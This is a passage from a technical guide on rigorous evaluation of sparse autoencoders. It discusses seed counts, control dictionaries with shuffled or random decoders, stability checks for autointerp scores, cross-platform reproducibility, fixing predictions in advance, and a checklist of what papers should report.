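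Someone who lacks the resources to train SAEs can still score two published ones repeatedly. Scoring each five times on sae-probes would take 1 to 2.5 hours. The conclusion would apply only to those two SAEs, not to their designs.

A larger project could compare five designs at three sparsity levels with six seeds, which makes 90 SAEs and 270 hours of training. It could then retrain the two leading designs on 1.5 billion tokens at one sparsity level with six new seeds each, which would take another 144 hours. The second stage needs new seeds because luck probably raised the leading designs' scores in the first. This stage also tests whether the order holds after longer training, since the best design on SCR changed with the token budget in Ghosh and colleagues' experiments on Qwen.

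### Dictionaries that should fail

More runs don't help if a metric rewards the wrong thing. A cheap check is to score a few dictionaries that ought to do badly, such as Chanin's versions of the 16,384-latent Gemma Scope SAE with shuffled decoder vectors or random weights. For the random one, Chanin tuned a single activation threshold on 20,000 tokens until its L0 was 124.5, almost the same as the original's 124.7. Matching L0 is important because a denser random SAE gives a probe more to work with. These are the mean scores over three scoring seeds for four of the metrics, on a reduced version of the benchmark:

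| Metric | Trained | Shuffled decoder | Random, same L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Autointerp | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| SCR, 10 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Sae-probes and autointerp don't use the decoder, so these two alone can't support a claim of better decoder directions. The random SAE provides a floor, and the trained SAE scores only 0.096 above it on autointerp. A gap of 0.01 between two designs is therefore about a tenth of the gain from training.

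Chanin concludes that TPP detects the shuffled decoder, but the evidence is weak. The difference in TPP scores was 0.042, below the threshold of about 0.048 for three scorings each with standard deviations of 0.029 and 0.008. The scores are also comparable only within this table. The same SAE scored 0.806 on sae-probes in Chanin's main experiments, and the listed reductions to the benchmark don't explain why its score in this table is different.

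Controls need several seeds too, since one random SAE could do unusually well. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), a study of image models, compares five ordinary trained SAEs with five that have random decoders and five trained on artificial activations. The artificial activations are drawn from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the real ones. If the SAEs trained on them did as well as the ordinary SAEs on some measure, that measure would reflect only the covariance of the activations. The study also uses separate seeds for training and measurement, so that training noise can be distinguished from measurement noise.

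An easy control can be misleading. *PhysSAE* compares latents in networks that solve physics equations with smooth physical quantities, such as the slope of a wave. Every quantity passed when the control was to shuffle its values across the grid points, which destroys its smoothness. The paper instead used untrained networks and networks trained on other equations as controls, and counted a result only if it exceeded 95% of the results from those networks. The best latent then passed for 13 of 25 quantities.

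Overlap is measured between pairs of runs. Five runs form ten pairs, but each run appears in four of them, so the ten overlaps are not independent. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* treats them as dependent for this reason. One simple way to account for the dependence is to leave out one run at a time, along with all its pairs, and see how much the average overlap changes.

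### Checks on the scoring pipeline

For autointerp, van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check in which the researcher repeats the evaluation while changing one factor, by default the random draw of passages. Across the repeats, the ICC of the latents' scores should be at least 0.5, and the lists of top-scoring latents should overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance. Comparing the wording of the descriptions cannot replace this check, because the descriptions stayed similar even when the scores changed a lot.

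This is a good check for selecting particular latents. In van der Ben and colleagues' experiments, no metric reached an ICC of 0.5 when the draw changed. The check is too strict for ranking designs, because most of the noise in single latents cancels in an average over a thousand of them. A more relevant check would score every SAE under several draws and corpora, and compute the ICC with SAEs, not latents, as the units.

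Their reporting checklist includes the corpus, the number of activating passages and how they were chosen, the number of draws, the explainer model and its version, and at least one measure of stability. It leaves out the judge, which they kept fixed in their experiments, and the number of latents scored. Both affect the average, so papers should report them too.

The report should also list exact software versions. SAEBench's RAVEL test crashed with one recent version of a common library until Chanin patched it. Other differences are harder to notice. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, ran the same code with the same seeds on Windows and Linux builds of one version of PyTorch, the library that trained the SAEs. A poorly trained SAE matched 19 known features on Windows and 18 on Linux, because one similarity was very close to the cut-off. Bal therefore promises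 identical files only within one fixed environment. On other systems, most numbers should agree to within one part in 10,000, and counts near a cut-off to within one.

### Fixing the predictions in advance

Researchers who see their results before choosing a metric, sparsity level or threshold can pick one that favours their method, often without meaning to. To guard against this, *PhysSAE* fixed its predictions in advance. After developing the analysis on some equations, it wrote five predictions into the analysis code, with their thresholds and rules for scoring them automatically. Before training networks on three new equations, it stored a dated record with a hash of the code, a short string that would change if anyone edited the code.

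All five predictions held, and 23 of their 24 items passed. One prediction was that a quantity any network can represent would not beat the untrained networks by the required margin. This kind of prediction can expose a test that everything passes. The rules were fairly lenient, since a prediction counted as correct if two thirds of its items passed, but they are public.

Researchers ranking SAEs could use the same procedure. They would name the main metric and its settings, the sparsity levels, the number of seeds and the smallest gap that counts as a win. They would also say how they would handle failed runs, because dropping a run with many dead latents raises a design's average. A hash can't show that nobody ran the experiment beforehand, so recording the plan on an outside site and using new seeds for the final runs would make the result more convincing.

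### What to report

| Item | What the paper should give |
|---|---|
| Training runs | Number per variant, every run's score, mean and standard deviation |
| Seeds | Whether they change initial weights, data order or data sample, and what the variants share |
| Dictionaries | Width, measured L0, training tokens, and dead and duplicate latents |
| Tuning | Settings tried for each variant, and how the final one was chosen |
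| Scoring | Metric settings, scorings per SAE, corpus, explainer, judge and software versions |
| Gaps | Difference with a 95% interval, and the number of pairs and metrics tested |
| Ranking | A range of ranks for each variant |
| Controls | Scores of a random SAE at the same L0 and an SAE with a shuffled decoder |
| Plan | Main metric, smallest gap that counts, and the date when both were fixed |
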